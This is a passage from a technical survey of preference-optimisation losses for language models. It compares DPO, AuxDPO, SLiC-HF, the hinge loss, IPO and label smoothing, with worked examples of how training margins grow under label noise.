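This error matters more when the preferences are circular. Suppose people compare the three pairs equally often and prefer A to B, B to C and A to C 73% of the time each. The best logistic fit predicts 66%, 66% and 80%. Its average loss is 0.011 above the minimum, for which the guarantee allows a shortfall of up to 15 percentage points in reward accuracy. The actual shortfall is zero because the fit still ranks all three pairs correctly. Preferences that have a clear order but do not fit Bradley-Terry can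 therefore distort the size of the margins without reversing their signs. If people instead prefer C to A 73% of the time, the preferences are circular and the best fit gives all three responses the same score. Reward accuracy then falls from 73% to 50%, counting ties as half.

The theory's bound on the error from limited network size is of little practical use for language. For smooth rewards, the bound shrinks in proportion to (LN)^(−4/d), where L is the network's depth, N is its width and d is the number of coordinates that describe a prompt and a response. With d = 1,000, doubling the width reduces the bound by only 0.3%. The theory also models the policy as a reference model reweighted by a separate scoring network, whereas a real policy produces its probabilities token by token.

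Wills and colleagues exclude preferences on which everyone agrees, because the log-odds would be infinite. This rules out many datasets labelled by a program, such as the one in Rafailov and colleagues' film-review experiment, where the chosen response was always the one a sentiment classifier scored as more positive. *Mind the Gap* also gives guarantees for preferences that don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, with extra terms for the approximation error.

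### When the policy cannot represent the reward

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, study the opposite case, in which preferences follow Bradley-Terry exactly but the policy is too limited to express the true rewards. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so its implicit rewards cover only a small part of all possible reward functions.

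DPO provably chooses, from the rewards the policy can express, those whose predicted preference probabilities are closest to the true ones. KL divergence measures closeness, with each pair of responses weighted in proportion to how often the dataset compares it. If the policy can express the true rewards, these weights make no difference, because one solution fits every pair. Otherwise, they determine which pairs the policy fits well at the expense of others.

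The example has three responses, best, middle and worst, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives them probabilities proportional to e^(−θ), e^θ and 1. The reference model is the policy at θ = 0, where each response has a probability of one third. Raising θ makes the middle response more likely and the best response less likely, so the policy cannot favour both over the worst.

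Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the middle and the worst response. The middle response wins 73% of them, and DPO raises θ until the policy predicts this. With β = 1 it stops at θ = 1, while RLHF with the true rewards would settle close to θ = −1:

| | Best | Middle | Worst | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO | 9% | 67% | 24% | 0.85 |
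| RLHF | 67% | 9% | 24% | 1.42 |

DPO makes the policy worse than the reference model here, even with unlimited data, accurate labels and perfect optimisation, but only because the dataset is very uneven. With these rewards, DPO moves θ in the wrong direction only if the dataset compares the middle response with the worst more than about 3.6 times as often as it compares each of the other two pairs. With equal numbers of comparisons, θ falls and the best response gains probability.

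It is less clear how often this happens in large language models. Gopalan and colleagues note that there are typically far fewer training pairs than parameters. A policy with that many parameters may be able to fit all its training pairs at once, in which case the counts would no longer force it to trade off one pair against another. It would be harder to determine what happens to responses that the dataset never compares.

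The proposed remedy, AuxDPO, relies on the fact that different reward functions can lead RLHF to the same policy. Near the reference model, a reward function affects RLHF only through the average of r(x, y)∇log π_ref(y|x) over the reference model's responses. AuxDPO adds a trainable number to the implicit reward of every response in the dataset and penalises sets of numbers that would change this average. In the example, it can add 1.5 to the implicit rewards of both the best and the middle response. This accounts for their wins over the worst response, so θ can reflect that the best response beats the middle one.

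To test AuxDPO, Gopalan and colleagues trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B on general preference data from UltraFeedback and another on pairs made from MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects. Each MMLU-Pro pair had a correct answer as the chosen response and a wrong one as the rejected response. They then measured both versions' accuracy on MMLU-Pro. Before this training, the model answered 25.4% of the questions correctly.

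| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| DPOP | 32.6% | 48.3% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

DPOP is a variant of DPO that penalises falls in the chosen response's probability. AuxDPO came first in both columns. With two smaller models, it beat DPO in every setting, although IPO beat it in one of those settings. The results fit the theory but don't isolate the cause, because an extra number for every response could also absorb some label noise, and IPO and DPOP improved on DPO's accuracy without correcting for misspecification.

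### Separating the loss from the model of human choice

In *DPO Unchained*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) question whether a pairwise loss needs the Bradley-Terry model. Their argument uses proper losses, which score predicted probabilities and are lowest on average when the prediction equals the true probability. Substituting the Bradley-Terry formula p = σ(βρ) into the proper loss −log p gives the DPO loss, log(1 + exp(−βρ)).

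Zhou and colleagues' main theorem is that some proper loss connects any training loss that falls strictly as the margin rises with any strictly increasing function that turns a margin into a choice probability. A developer can therefore choose the training loss and the function independently. The training loss doesn't have to be convex, although almost all DPO variants use a convex one. Zhou and colleagues conclude that designers of new losses can ignore the model of human choice, and that DPO is one narrow special case.

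The broader choice model also allows people to decline to answer. Under Bradley-Terry, the probabilities of choosing each response add up to 100%. In the broader model they can add up to less, for example 50% and 20%, with 30% of people making no choice. The theorem rules out IPO's squared loss, which rises again beyond its target. As stated, the theorem also excludes the hinge loss, which is flat beyond its margin.

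Fewer losses are suitable if the margins must represent real preference rates. A suitable proper loss may exist, but pairwise training applies the same function to every pair, and that function determines which margin the policy learns. For example, if 73% of people prefer the chosen response, the exponential loss exp(−βρ) has its lowest average at a scaled margin of 0.5, half the value for the logistic loss. The Bradley-Terry formula would convert this margin into a preference rate of 62%, but recovering 73% requires σ(2βρ). Both losses give the margin the right sign, so the mismatch matters only to someone who uses the margin as a probability or a reward gap.

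Changing the log-ratio inside ρ is harder than changing the loss around it. Zhou and colleagues allow other penalties to replace KL divergence in the RLHF objective, as long as they come from a proper loss. With more than two possible responses, KL is the only such penalty, up to constants, for which a response's implicit reward depends only on its own probability, apart from a constant that cancels within a pair. With other penalties, the implicit reward can also depend on the probabilities of all the other responses, which makes it impractical to compute for a language model unless the penalty has special structure.

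Zhou and colleagues support the theory with what they call a toy experiment, which compares three versions of a new loss with the exponential loss. The three versions won 45%, 55% and 53% of the comparisons.

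## The hinge loss

The logistic loss keeps pushing on every pair, however large its margin has become. The hinge loss stops at a target:

max(0, 1 − βρ)

With β = 0.1, this loss falls linearly until ρ = 10 and is zero for larger ρ. The earlier hinge losses in SLiC and SLiC-HF had no reference model.

### From SLiC to SLiC-HF

In the 2022 version of SLiC, a fine-tuned model wrote several candidate texts for each input. Zhao, Khalman and colleagues ranked the candidates by how closely the model's internal representations of them matched those of the target text. They compared four ways of training on the rankings, using a 500-million-parameter model and four summarisation datasets. The gains below are relative improvements over the fine-tuned model in ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with the target text.

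| Loss | Aim of training | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge, constant target | The better of two candidates leads by a fixed gap in log-probability | 4.3% |
| Hinge, variable target | The gap grows with the difference in similarity to the target text | 3.6% |
| Hinge over a list | The gap grows with the distance between two candidates in the ranking | 3.5% |
| Expected similarity | The candidates have a high average similarity, weighted by probability | 3.5% |

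The constant target did best, even though it does not account for how much better one candidate is than the other. However, the differences are small and ROUGE measures similarity to one target text, so these results are weak evidence about human preferences.

SLiC-HF uses the hinge with the constant target, but people or a ranking model decide which response is better. Its loss for one pair is

max(0, δ − log π_θ(y_w|x) + log π_θ(y_l|x)) − λ log π_θ(y_ref|x)

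Here δ is the target margin, but it applies to the policy's own log-probability gap rather than to ρ. The last term, weighted by λ, is the SFT term on a text y_ref. In SLiC-HF, y_ref is either the human-written summary from the SFT data or the highest-ranked candidate.

*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2024) derives the gradient for a version in which y_ref is the chosen response. While the gap is below δ, the loss raises the chosen response's log-probability with a weight of 1 + λ and lowers the rejected response's with a weight of 1. Above δ, only the supervised term remains, which raises the chosen response's log-probability with a weight of λ. Training therefore continues to change the policy even after every pair has reached its target.

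### The 2023 summarisation study

Zhao, Joshi and colleagues tested SLiC-HF on the Reddit TL;DR dataset with a 770-million-parameter T5 model and δ = 1. In the main version, the SFT model generated eight summaries of each post, and an 11-billion-parameter ranking model compared them in a knockout tournament, which produced seven pairs. The win rate is the share of posts for which the ranking model ranked the policy's summary above the human-written one.

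| Training | Words per summary | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 23.6 | 45.0% |
| More SFT on the best of eight summaries | 28.3 | 65.4% |
| SLiC-HF on human pairs | 41.0 | 82.9% |
| SLiC-HF on ranked summaries | 38.0 | 86.2% |

Continued SFT on the best summaries used the same ranking model but discarded the losing summaries. SLiC-HF's higher win rate, 86% compared with 65%, suggests that rejected responses contain useful information, though SLiC-HF also trained on more text per post. With an 11-billion-parameter policy, SLiC-HF raised the win rate from 62% to 96%. Ranking 64 candidates per post instead of eight made almost no difference.

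The ranking model had also labelled the training pairs, so a policy could raise its win rate by exploiting that model's mistakes. Human raters confirmed the improvement, however. Shown four summaries of each of 100 posts, they chose the SLiC-HF summary as the best 73% of the time, against 13% for the human-written summary and 5% each for SFT and further SFT. They also preferred SLiC-HF to a 6-billion-parameter model trained with PPO in 66% of comparisons. Some of that lead came from SLiC-HF's slightly longer summaries, since the two models did about equally well at matched lengths. Liu and colleagues later found signs of such exploitation on the same dataset, where SLiC's hinge loss beat the other losses when scored by the ranking model but lost to them when scored by a separate language model.

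Training directly on the 64,000 human pairs was less stable. The hinge loss fell as expected, but the summaries kept getting longer. The 82.9% in the table comes from a checkpoint that the ranking model selected before the summaries had grown too long. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues suspect the data caused this, because other models had written the summaries in those pairs.

The missing reference model may have contributed. A longer summary usually has a lower log-probability, so when the chosen summary is much shorter than the rejected one, the policy's gap often exceeds δ before training starts and the pair has no effect. The gap is usually below δ when the chosen summary is the longer one, so the policy would learn mostly from those pairs. This cannot be the whole explanation, because summary length stabilised under the same hinge loss when the SFT model had written both summaries.

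### Adding the reference model

Liu and colleagues turned SLiC's hinge into a counterpart of DPO in two steps. They first set δ = 1/β and multiplied the hinge by β, which gives

max(0, 1 − β[log π_θ(y_w|x) − log π_θ(y_l|x)])

They then replaced each log-probability with a policy-versus-reference log-ratio, which turns the bracket into ρ. The resulting loss is max(0, 1 − βρ), which they call "hinge-norm" because it is a hinge loss on normalised likelihood. They usually set β = 0.05, which gives a target margin of 1/β = 20.

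Including the reference model in the loss changes which pairs influence training at the start. In the earlier section on computing the margin, the reference model's log-probability gaps for the two pairs were 3 and −12. SLiC-HF's hinge with δ = 1 gives these pairs losses of 0 and 13 respectively, so only the second pair, which the starting model ranks wrongly, influences training. The normalised hinge starts with a loss of 1 on both.

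Liu and colleagues also dropped the supervised term, because it brought no strong gain. With SLiC's original hinge and no supervised term, their language-model judge preferred the policy's summaries to the human-written ones 67.3% of the time. When they included the term with a weight λ from 0.5 to 500, the figure stayed between 67.4% and 67.8%. This is surprising, since a weight of 500 should make the supervised term dominate the hinge. They kept the best checkpoint from each run, so the test provides little evidence about whether the term prevents damage in longer training. In the 2022 experiments, adding the supervised term had increased the ROUGE gain from 3.5% to 4.1%.

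### The link to support vector machines

DPO applies logistic regression to preference pairs, while the normalised hinge applies the loss of a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates examples by a margin. The lecture notes *Machine Learning* (2025) contrast the hinge, which reaches zero only when the correct answer leads by a set amount, with the perceptron loss from the 1950s, which reaches zero as soon as the prediction is correct.

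A target margin of zero would not work for the normalised hinge, because every pair starts at ρ = 0 and the loss would already be zero when training starts. RRHF, which also trains on ranked responses, can use a target of zero because it has no reference model. Its log-probability gaps usually differ from zero at the start, and wrongly ranked responses produce a positive loss.

The lecture notes also describe a hinge for problems with many possible answers, which compares the correct answer with its strongest competitor. A preference loss compares the chosen response only with the rejected response in the dataset. A pair can therefore reach its target while the policy still gives a high probability to another bad response that is not in the dataset.

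### Two losses called SLiC

Papers use the name SLiC for hinge losses with and without a reference model. Liu and colleagues use it only for the hinge on the policy's own log-probabilities, and Yan and colleagues use it for that hinge plus the supervised term. But in *RainbowPO*, Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) list SLiC-HF as a method that uses the SFT model as its reference policy, and write the SLiC loss as a hinge on log-ratios.

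Software libraries use other names for the same normalised hinge. TRL offers it as the loss type "hinge", and the Hugging Face documentation for it mentions both the RSO and SLiC papers. torchtune, a fine-tuning library from PyTorch, calls it `RSOLoss`. A reader comparing published results for "SLiC" therefore has to check whether π_ref appears in the formula and whether the loss includes a supervised term.

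The SLiC-HF paper writes the target margin as β in one formula and δ in another, and gives its value as β = 1. This can cause confusion because setting β = 1 in TRL also gives a target of 1, but that target applies to ρ, not to the policy's own log-probability gap. TRL can also add a supervised term on the chosen response, but the hinge term still contains the reference model.

### Active and inactive pairs

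Taking β outside the normalised hinge makes its behaviour easier to see:

max(0, 1 − βρ) = β · max(0, 1/β − ρ)

The gradient for a pair is

- −β[∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x)] when ρ is below 1/β
- zero when ρ is above 1/β

A pair below its target is active and has a gradient weight of β. A pair above its target is inactive and has no effect on the update. With β = 0.1, the hinge and logistic losses compare as follows:

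| Margin ρ | Hinge loss | Hinge weight | Logistic weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 6 | 0.1 | 0.099 |
| −10 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.073 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.038 |
| 9.9 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.027 |
| 15 | 0 | 0 | 0.018 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0.0007 |

At ρ = 0, where every pair starts, the hinge weight is β and the logistic weight is β/2. The first hinge update is therefore twice as large under plain gradient descent. Optimisers that rescale gradients, such as Adam, cancel most of this difference. As ρ approaches the target, the hinge weight stays constant while the logistic weight falls, so their ratio rises to about 3.7. Beyond the target, the hinge weight is zero, while the logistic weight remains positive.

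The worked pair with ρ = 5 has a hinge loss of 0.5 and stays active until ρ = 10. To get there, training has to raise the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one by another factor of 148.

The graph of the hinge loss has a kink at the target, where its slope jumps from −β to zero. A pair at 9.9 gets the same weight as one at −50, so its next update may carry it well past 10. *SLIME* (2026) softens this change in a hinge without a reference model. If Δ is the policy's log-probability gap, its loss is, up to a constant factor,

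max(0, m_h − Δ) · σ(−κ(Δ − m_s))

The loss becomes zero at the hard margin m_h, and the second factor makes it fade around a soft margin m_s, with the constant κ setting how sharply. With m_s = 6, m_h = 10 and κ = 1, the gradient weight is about 1.0 at Δ = 0, rises to 1.5 at Δ = 6, and falls to 0.02 just before the cut-off at 10. The loss still has an exact cut-off, but pairs just below it no longer get full-sized updates.

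### Support vectors in a language model

In a linear SVM, the final classifier depends only on the support vectors, which are the examples at or short of the target margin. Deleting all the other examples and retraining would give the same classifier. Active pairs have a similar role here, since they alone determine the next update.

The similarity is looser for a language model because the set of active pairs changes during training. Every pair starts out active, so a pair that is now inactive has already influenced the weights, and training without it could produce a different policy. An inactive pair can also become active again, because all pairs share the same weights and an update for one pair changes the margins of others.

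Suppose an update for pair A raises A's margin by 2 and lowers B's by 1, while an update for pair B raises B's margin by 2 and lowers A's by 1. The target margin is 10. A has just reached it, and B is at 5.

| Step | Active pairs | A's margin afterwards | B's margin afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 10 | 5 |
| 1 | B | 9 | 7 |
| 2 | A and B | 10 | 8 |
| 3 | B | 9 | 10 |
| 4 | A | 11 | 9 |
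| 5 | B | 10 | 11 |

Pair A drops out of the gradient and returns twice before both pairs' margins stay at or above the target. Under the hinge loss, updates that improve B can reduce A's margin without penalty until it reaches the target. Under the logistic loss, A would keep a smaller weight throughout and partly counteract the updates for B, even when A's margin was already large.

An advantage of the hinge loss is that only pairs that have not reached the margin produce updates. *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints* (2025) gives this as a reason to use a hinge for models with half a billion parameters, arguing that the logistic loss wastes computation on pairs the model already classifies correctly. It applies the hinge to each response's implicit reward separately instead of to ρ, but the argument is the same. The reduction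 in computation is probably modest, because the policy still has to process both responses to determine whether a pair has reached the margin, so software can at most skip calculating the gradient.

The same paper claims that the hinge focuses computation on ambiguous pairs, but this is only partly true, because a badly misordered pair gets the same weight as one just short of its target. Late in training, as correctly labelled pairs reach their targets and drop out, mislabelled pairs may remain active and make up a growing share of each update. If 28 of the 32 pairs in a batch are inactive, the whole update depends on the other four. The logistic loss also gives misordered pairs a large weight, but correctly ordered pairs keep some influence.

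### Margins without probabilities

The hinge loss has no formula for turning a margin into a preference probability, as the logistic loss does with σ(βρ). It also sets the same target margin for every pair with a recorded winner, whether 60% or 95% of people would agree with the label. Margins beyond the target are even less informative. If one pair ends at ρ = 10 and another at ρ = 15, both have zero loss, and the difference may only reflect the size of the last update or the influence of other pairs.

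Tang and colleagues' equivalence with the KL-regularised objective still applies to the hinge loss, but the reward in that objective is then fitted with the hinge loss. A reward gap of 1 means the pair has reached its target margin, whereas under Bradley-Terry it means a 73% probability that the higher-reward response is preferred.

This matters little if the policy only has to write responses, but more if a developer wants to use implicit rewards to estimate how strongly people prefer one response to another. The standard remedy for SVMs is Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to the trained classifier's scores on held-out examples. A developer could do the same with ρ, but would need enough labelled pairs that the policy had not trained on.

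## Where each loss drives the margin during training

If all the labels for a pair agree, they push its margin up. Labels that disagree push it in opposite directions, and the margin at which these pushes balance depends on the loss.

### The best margin when labels disagree

Suppose many people compare the same two responses, and the first response wins with probability p, which is above one half. Let ρ be the first response's log-ratio minus the second's. When someone prefers the second response, the two swap places in the loss and ρ changes sign, so the average loss is

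p · f(βρ) + (1 − p) · f(−βρ)

For the logistic loss, the minimum is the log-odds of the preference, βρ = log(p/(1 − p)), as the section on that loss showed. For the squared loss, in the form that Tang and colleagues use for IPO, the average expands to

p(βρ − 1)² + (1 − p)(βρ + 1)² = (βρ)² − 2(2p − 1)βρ + 1

which is lowest at βρ = 2p − 1.

For the hinge loss, both majority and minority labels contribute while βρ is between −1 and 1. The average loss in this range is 1 − (2p − 1)βρ, which falls as ρ rises. Above βρ = 1, the majority labels have zero loss and only the minority labels contribute. The average loss is then (1 − p)(1 + βρ), which rises with ρ. The minimum is therefore at βρ = 1 for any p between one half and 1. If p = 1, however, every margin of at least 1/β is a minimum, and training that starts from ρ = 0 stops at ρ = 1/β.

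With β = 0.1, the best values of ρ are:

| Share preferring the first response | Logistic | Hinge | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 10 | 2 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 10 | 6 |
| 99% | 46 | 10 | 9.8 |
| 100% | infinite | 10 | 10 |

The best margin depends on the size of the majority only under the logistic and squared losses. As the majority grows from 99% to 100%, the best margin rises by 0.2 under the squared loss and from 46 to infinity under the logistic loss.

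Even when the first response is preferred only 80% of the time, the margins are large. They multiply the odds of the first response against the second, relative to the reference model, by about 400 under the squared loss, 22,000 under the hinge loss and a million under the logistic loss.

### IPO's objection to the logistic loss

Azar and colleagues object to DPO mainly because of the infinite entry in the table. In their general objective, the reward for a response is Ψ(q), where q is the probability that people prefer it to a response from the dataset's source, and a KL penalty is subtracted. If Ψ(q) is the log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)), and preferences follow Bradley-Terry, this objective has the same optimum as RLHF and DPO.

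Log-odds have no upper limit. Raising a preference from 50% to 80% multiplies the odds by four, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.75%, so both changes add the same amount to the objective. A unanimous preference has infinite log-odds, which outweigh any finite penalty. If there are only two responses and everyone prefers the first, the optimal policy gives the second zero probability, whatever the value of β.

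Azar and colleagues demonstrate this with three responses, A, B and C, and a reference model that gives each a probability of one third. The dataset labels A as better than B, B as better than C, and A as better than C. They trained a policy with three adjustable scores for 18,000 steps, with ten random seeds per setting. Under DPO, the policy always ended up producing only A, at every regularisation strength they tried.

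IPO sets Ψ(q) = q, so a response's reward is its probability of beating a random response from the dataset's source. These rewards lie between 0 and 1, which keeps the optimal margins finite.

When training on recorded labels, IPO uses each pair twice, once with the winner first and once with the loser first. With τ as the weight of the KL penalty, the target for ρ is 1/τ in the first case and 0 in the second. The sum of the two squared errors is lowest at ρ = 1/(2τ), halfway between the targets. Setting β = 2τ gives the target of 1/β in Tang and colleagues' form.

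In the three-response example, the margins cannot all equal 1/β, because A's margin over C is the sum of A's margin over B and B's over C. IPO's loss is lowest when the two smaller margins are each 2/(3β) and the largest is 4/(3β). With β = 1, the policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 56%, 29% and 15%. With β = 0.1, it gives A 99.9%, almost the same as DPO's result. IPO lets β control the policy's distance from the reference model, but a developer still has to choose a β large enough to keep the two close.

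Azar and colleagues also report that DPO removes any response that never wins. They consider such responses more common in real data because, when there are many responses, most are compared only a few times. The dataset printed for this test seems to contain a mistake, since its only two labels, A over B and B over A, would leave the probabilities of A, B and C unchanged. If C also loses once to A, the logistic loss pushes C's probability towards zero, while the squared loss with β = 1 leaves it at 16%.

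In another example with four responses, one beats each of the others 75% of the time, while a second beats one rival 99% of the time but loses to the other two 75% of the time. Azar and colleagues report that IPO favours the first and DPO the second. This is hard to reconcile with the formulas if the data compare every pair equally often. At the optimum of DPO's logistic loss, each response's predicted number of wins matches its actual number, so the response with the most wins has the highest score. IPO's squared loss also ranks responses by total wins. The rankings would differ only if pairs were sampled unevenly or training stopped before the optimum.

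Standard RLHF trains its reward model with the same logistic loss, so it should have the same problem. Azar and colleagues suggest that the problem is less severe in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its reward gaps finite. DPO has no separate reward model to regularise. Developers can still stop DPO training early, which Azar and colleagues acknowledge as a partial remedy.

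### Whether real preferences are one-sided

People rarely agree unanimously about which of two answers is better, so the case where the best logistic margin is infinite might seem unimportant. *ROPO* (2024) reports that many studies have found noise in 20–40% of preference labels, from both human and model judges. *RE-PO* lists annotator errors, inconsistent instructions, differences in expertise, and careless or hostile labelling among the causes. Some disagreement is not error, because judgements also vary between people and contexts, as *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) points out. If 20% of labels for a pair go against the majority, the best logistic margin at β = 0.1 is 13.9, not far above the hinge loss's 10.

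Training uses the recorded labels, which can be unanimous even when the population is not. Each pair usually has only one label, so no disagreement can be recorded. Even with more labels, if 80% of people prefer the first response, three labels all agree 52% of the time and five labels 33% of the time.

In the three-response example, suppose people have no preference, so each of the three labels is a coin flip. In two of the eight possible outcomes, the labels form a cycle, and the best logistic fit gives all three responses equal scores. In the other six (75% of cases), the labels form a complete ranking, and the logistic loss would drive the policy towards a single response that nobody prefers.

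Unlike in this example, a language model uses the same weights for all pairs. A mislabelled pair can therefore counteract the updates from similar pairs with correct labels, much as conflicting labels for a single pair counteract each other. The data are one-sided in practice only if the policy can fit every label at once, which a large model may be able to do.

The margin also depends on how long training lasts. During the first pass through the data, the policy reaches each pair without having trained on it, so the pair's margin at that point depends on what the policy has learned from other pairs. Conflicting labels can hold margins down at this stage. Over many passes, the policy can memorise individual labels, including wrong ones, and each pair behaves more as if its label were unanimous.

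An infinite optimal margin is harmless if training stops long before the margin becomes large, so the speed at which the margin grows matters as much as its optimal value. For this reason, Im and Li, in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analyse DPO, IPO and SLiC over a finite number of training steps instead of assuming that training converges.

### Margin growth for one isolated pair

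Consider a single pair with a unanimous label, trained by plain gradient descent. One step changes the weights by the learning rate η times the gradient weight times ∇ρ. This raises ρ by about η‖∇ρ‖² times the gradient weight, where ‖∇ρ‖² is the squared length of the gradient. If that length stays constant, time t can stand for the number of steps multiplied by η‖∇ρ‖², and the margin grows at a speed equal to the gradient weight:

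- Logistic: dρ/dt = β/(1 + e^(βρ))
- Hinge: dρ/dt = β below the target, and 0 above it
- Squared: dρ/dt = 2β(1 − βρ)

Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, solve the logistic and squared cases. For the logistic loss, they substitute u = e^(βρ), which gives du/dt = β²u/(1 + u). Integrating from ρ = 0 gives

e^(βρ) + βρ = 1 + β²t

For large t, the exponential is much larger than the other term on the left, so ρ is close to log(β²t)/β. The margin grows without limit, but each tenfold increase in training time adds the same amount, log(10)/β, or about 23 when β = 0.1.

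The solution for the squared loss is

ρ = (1 − e^(−2β²t))/β

so the margin approaches 1/β exponentially. The hinge case needs no calculus. The margin is βt until it reaches 1/β at t = 1/β², and then it stops. With β = 0.1, the three margins are:

| Time t | Logistic | Hinge | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.4 | 5 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 4.4 | 10 | 8.6 |
| 200 | 7.9 | 10 | 9.8 |
| 1,000 | 21.8 | 10 | 10 |
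| 10,000 | 45.7 | 10 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 69.0 | 10 | 10 |

The logistic loss produces the smallest margin early in training and the largest later, so the ranking of the three losses can depend on when training stops.

Mixed labels affect how fast the margin moves as well as where it settles. The hinge margin rises at a rate of (2p − 1)β until it reaches its target, so a pair with 60% agreement takes five times as long to get there as a unanimous one. Close to the optimum, the remaining gap shrinks at a rate of β²p(1 − p) under the logistic loss and 2β² under the squared loss, which makes the logistic loss about 12 times slower at p = 80% and 200 times slower at p = 99%. In a short run, the logistic margin for a 99% preference may therefore look much like the margin for a unanimous one, because it is still far below its limit of 46.

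### Margins measured in language models

Xu and colleagues tested these predictions mainly on Qwen3-8B. They trained it with low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to the model while its original weights stay frozen. The data came from 500 competition mathematics problems in the MATH dataset. The chosen responses were verified correct solutions and the rejected ones were incorrect, so the preferences were one-sided by construction.

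With β = 0.1, the DPO margin reached 1,540 after 2,000 steps, which means that the odds of the correct solution against the incorrect one had risen by a factor of about 10⁶⁶⁹. IPO's margin fluctuated around 5, its predicted target at τ = 0.1. Six other models, from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo, Mistral and DeepSeek families, ended with DPO margins between 204 and 629 and IPO margins between 0.5 and 7.2.

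These results strongly support the prediction that DPO margins become much larger than IPO margins, but are weaker evidence for the exact size of either. Four DPO runs that differed only in random seed had margins of 152, 348, 785 and 2,219 at step 1,000, while margins in the matching IPO runs ranged from 4.9 to 7.1. When Xu and colleagues varied IPO's target, the measured margins differed from it by 33% on average. They did not test the hinge loss.

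The formula for an isolated pair cannot explain a DPO margin of 1,540. At that margin, the gradient weight is about 10⁻⁶⁸, too small to represent as a standard 32-bit number, so the pair's own gradient would have stopped changing the margin long before. Updates for other pairs must have raised it further. The Adam optimiser may have contributed by enlarging small gradients. Xu and colleagues accept that Adam changes how fast the margin grows, and claim only that it keeps growing more and more slowly.

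The evidence that this growth slows is weaker than the evidence that the margin grows. In a run on 20 pairs, the DPO margin rose from 11 at step 50 to 156 at step 300. The isolated-pair formula predicts about 28 at step 300, or at most about 73 after allowing for the learning-rate warm-up and a fitted constant described below. In runs with more responses per prompt, a logarithmic curve fitted better than a straight line in two cases and worse in one. Xu and colleagues call this evidence consistent with logarithmic growth but not conclusive.

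### What label noise does to the margin

If everyone truly prefers the chosen response but a share ε of labels is flipped, p equals 1 − ε. The best logistic margin is then log((1 − ε)/ε)/β, which is finite for any ε above zero. Xu and colleagues call this a phase transition, because without noise the margin grows without limit. Under the squared loss, noise only lowers the best margin from 1/β to (1 − 2ε)/β, and the margin approaches this value at the same rate as it would without noise.

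Xu and colleagues tested the prediction by flipping labels in the MATH data:

| Labels flipped | Predicted DPO margin | Prediction with fitted constant | Measured DPO margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | infinite | infinite | 1,041 |
| 5% | 29 | 130 | 114 |
| 10% | 22 | 97 | 97 |
| 20% | 14 | 61 | 64 |

The fitted constant replaces β with β/4.4. Xu and colleagues estimated it from the run without noise and used it for every noise level, so the close match at 10% and 20% noise is better evidence than if they had fitted each level separately. The constant is hard to interpret because a factor that only changed the speed of training would not move the balance point. They attribute the shift to interactions between pairs but cannot predict its size in advance. On the full datasets, the fitted value was closer to β/1.9.

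Larger runs also support this. The table shows their final margins with the original labels and with 10% of the labels flipped. GSM8K contains school-level mathematics problems, and MBPP contains short programming tasks.

| Dataset | DPO, original | DPO, 10% flipped | IPO, original | IPO, 10% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 465 | 44 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| GSM8K | 257 | 41 | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| MBPP | 160 | 46 | 1.1 | 0.3 |

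Without noise, the DPO margins differ by a factor of almost three. With noise, they all fall between 41 and 46, a narrow range such as a common balance point would produce, but about twice the predicted 22. IPO's margins stay small, as predicted, but on MATH and MBPP they end well below the target of 5.

These experiments also bear on whether one label per pair makes data one-sided. If each flipped label stayed flipped throughout training, no pair had conflicting labels, and the margins would have kept growing if pairs shared no weights. The drop in the margins would then have to come from the shared weights. So modest label noise can restrain DPO even when no pair has conflicting labels, at least in runs of a few thousand steps with low-rank adapters. A model that trained for longer, or changed all its weights, might memorise more of the flipped labels and lose this restraint.

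### Label smoothing

Label smoothing produces the same effect without changing the data. The loss treats each recorded label as if it had a probability ε of being wrong:

−(1 − ε) log σ(βρ) − ε log σ(−βρ)

Eric Mitchell proposed this version in 2023 as conservative DPO. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) shows that its gradient weight is β[σ(−βρ) − ε], which is DPO's weight minus a constant. With β = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the weight is zero at ρ = 22 and negative at larger margins, where training reduces the margin. A pair with one label therefore has a finite optimum, as in IPO.

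If a label is wrong with probability ε, its exact negative log-likelihood is −log[(1 − ε)σ(βρ) + εσ(−βρ)]. This loss still falls as ρ grows, so for a single label it has no finite optimum. Chowdhury and colleagues derive the smoothed loss as an upper bound on this loss, and the finite target comes from using the bound instead of the exact likelihood.

Xu and colleagues varied ε in a smoothed version of SimPO, a logistic loss that averages log-probabilities over tokens and has no reference model. The final margin fell steadily from 1,605 at ε = 0.01 to 341 at ε = 0.2. The closed-form predictions at those two values are 46 and 14. Xu and colleagues describe the observed margins as 25 to 35 times the predictions, although the ratios in their results range from about 21 to 36.

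Part of this gap may come from a difference in units. The loss sets its target for per-token averages, but the reported margins are probably sums over tokens, because a per-token margin of 832, the value reported at ε = 0.05, would require implausibly small token probabilities. The experiment is also only weak evidence that smoothing prevents unlimited growth. Xu and colleagues report that the run without smoothing passed 500 and was still rising, but three of the smoothed runs ended above 800.

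### Robust DPO

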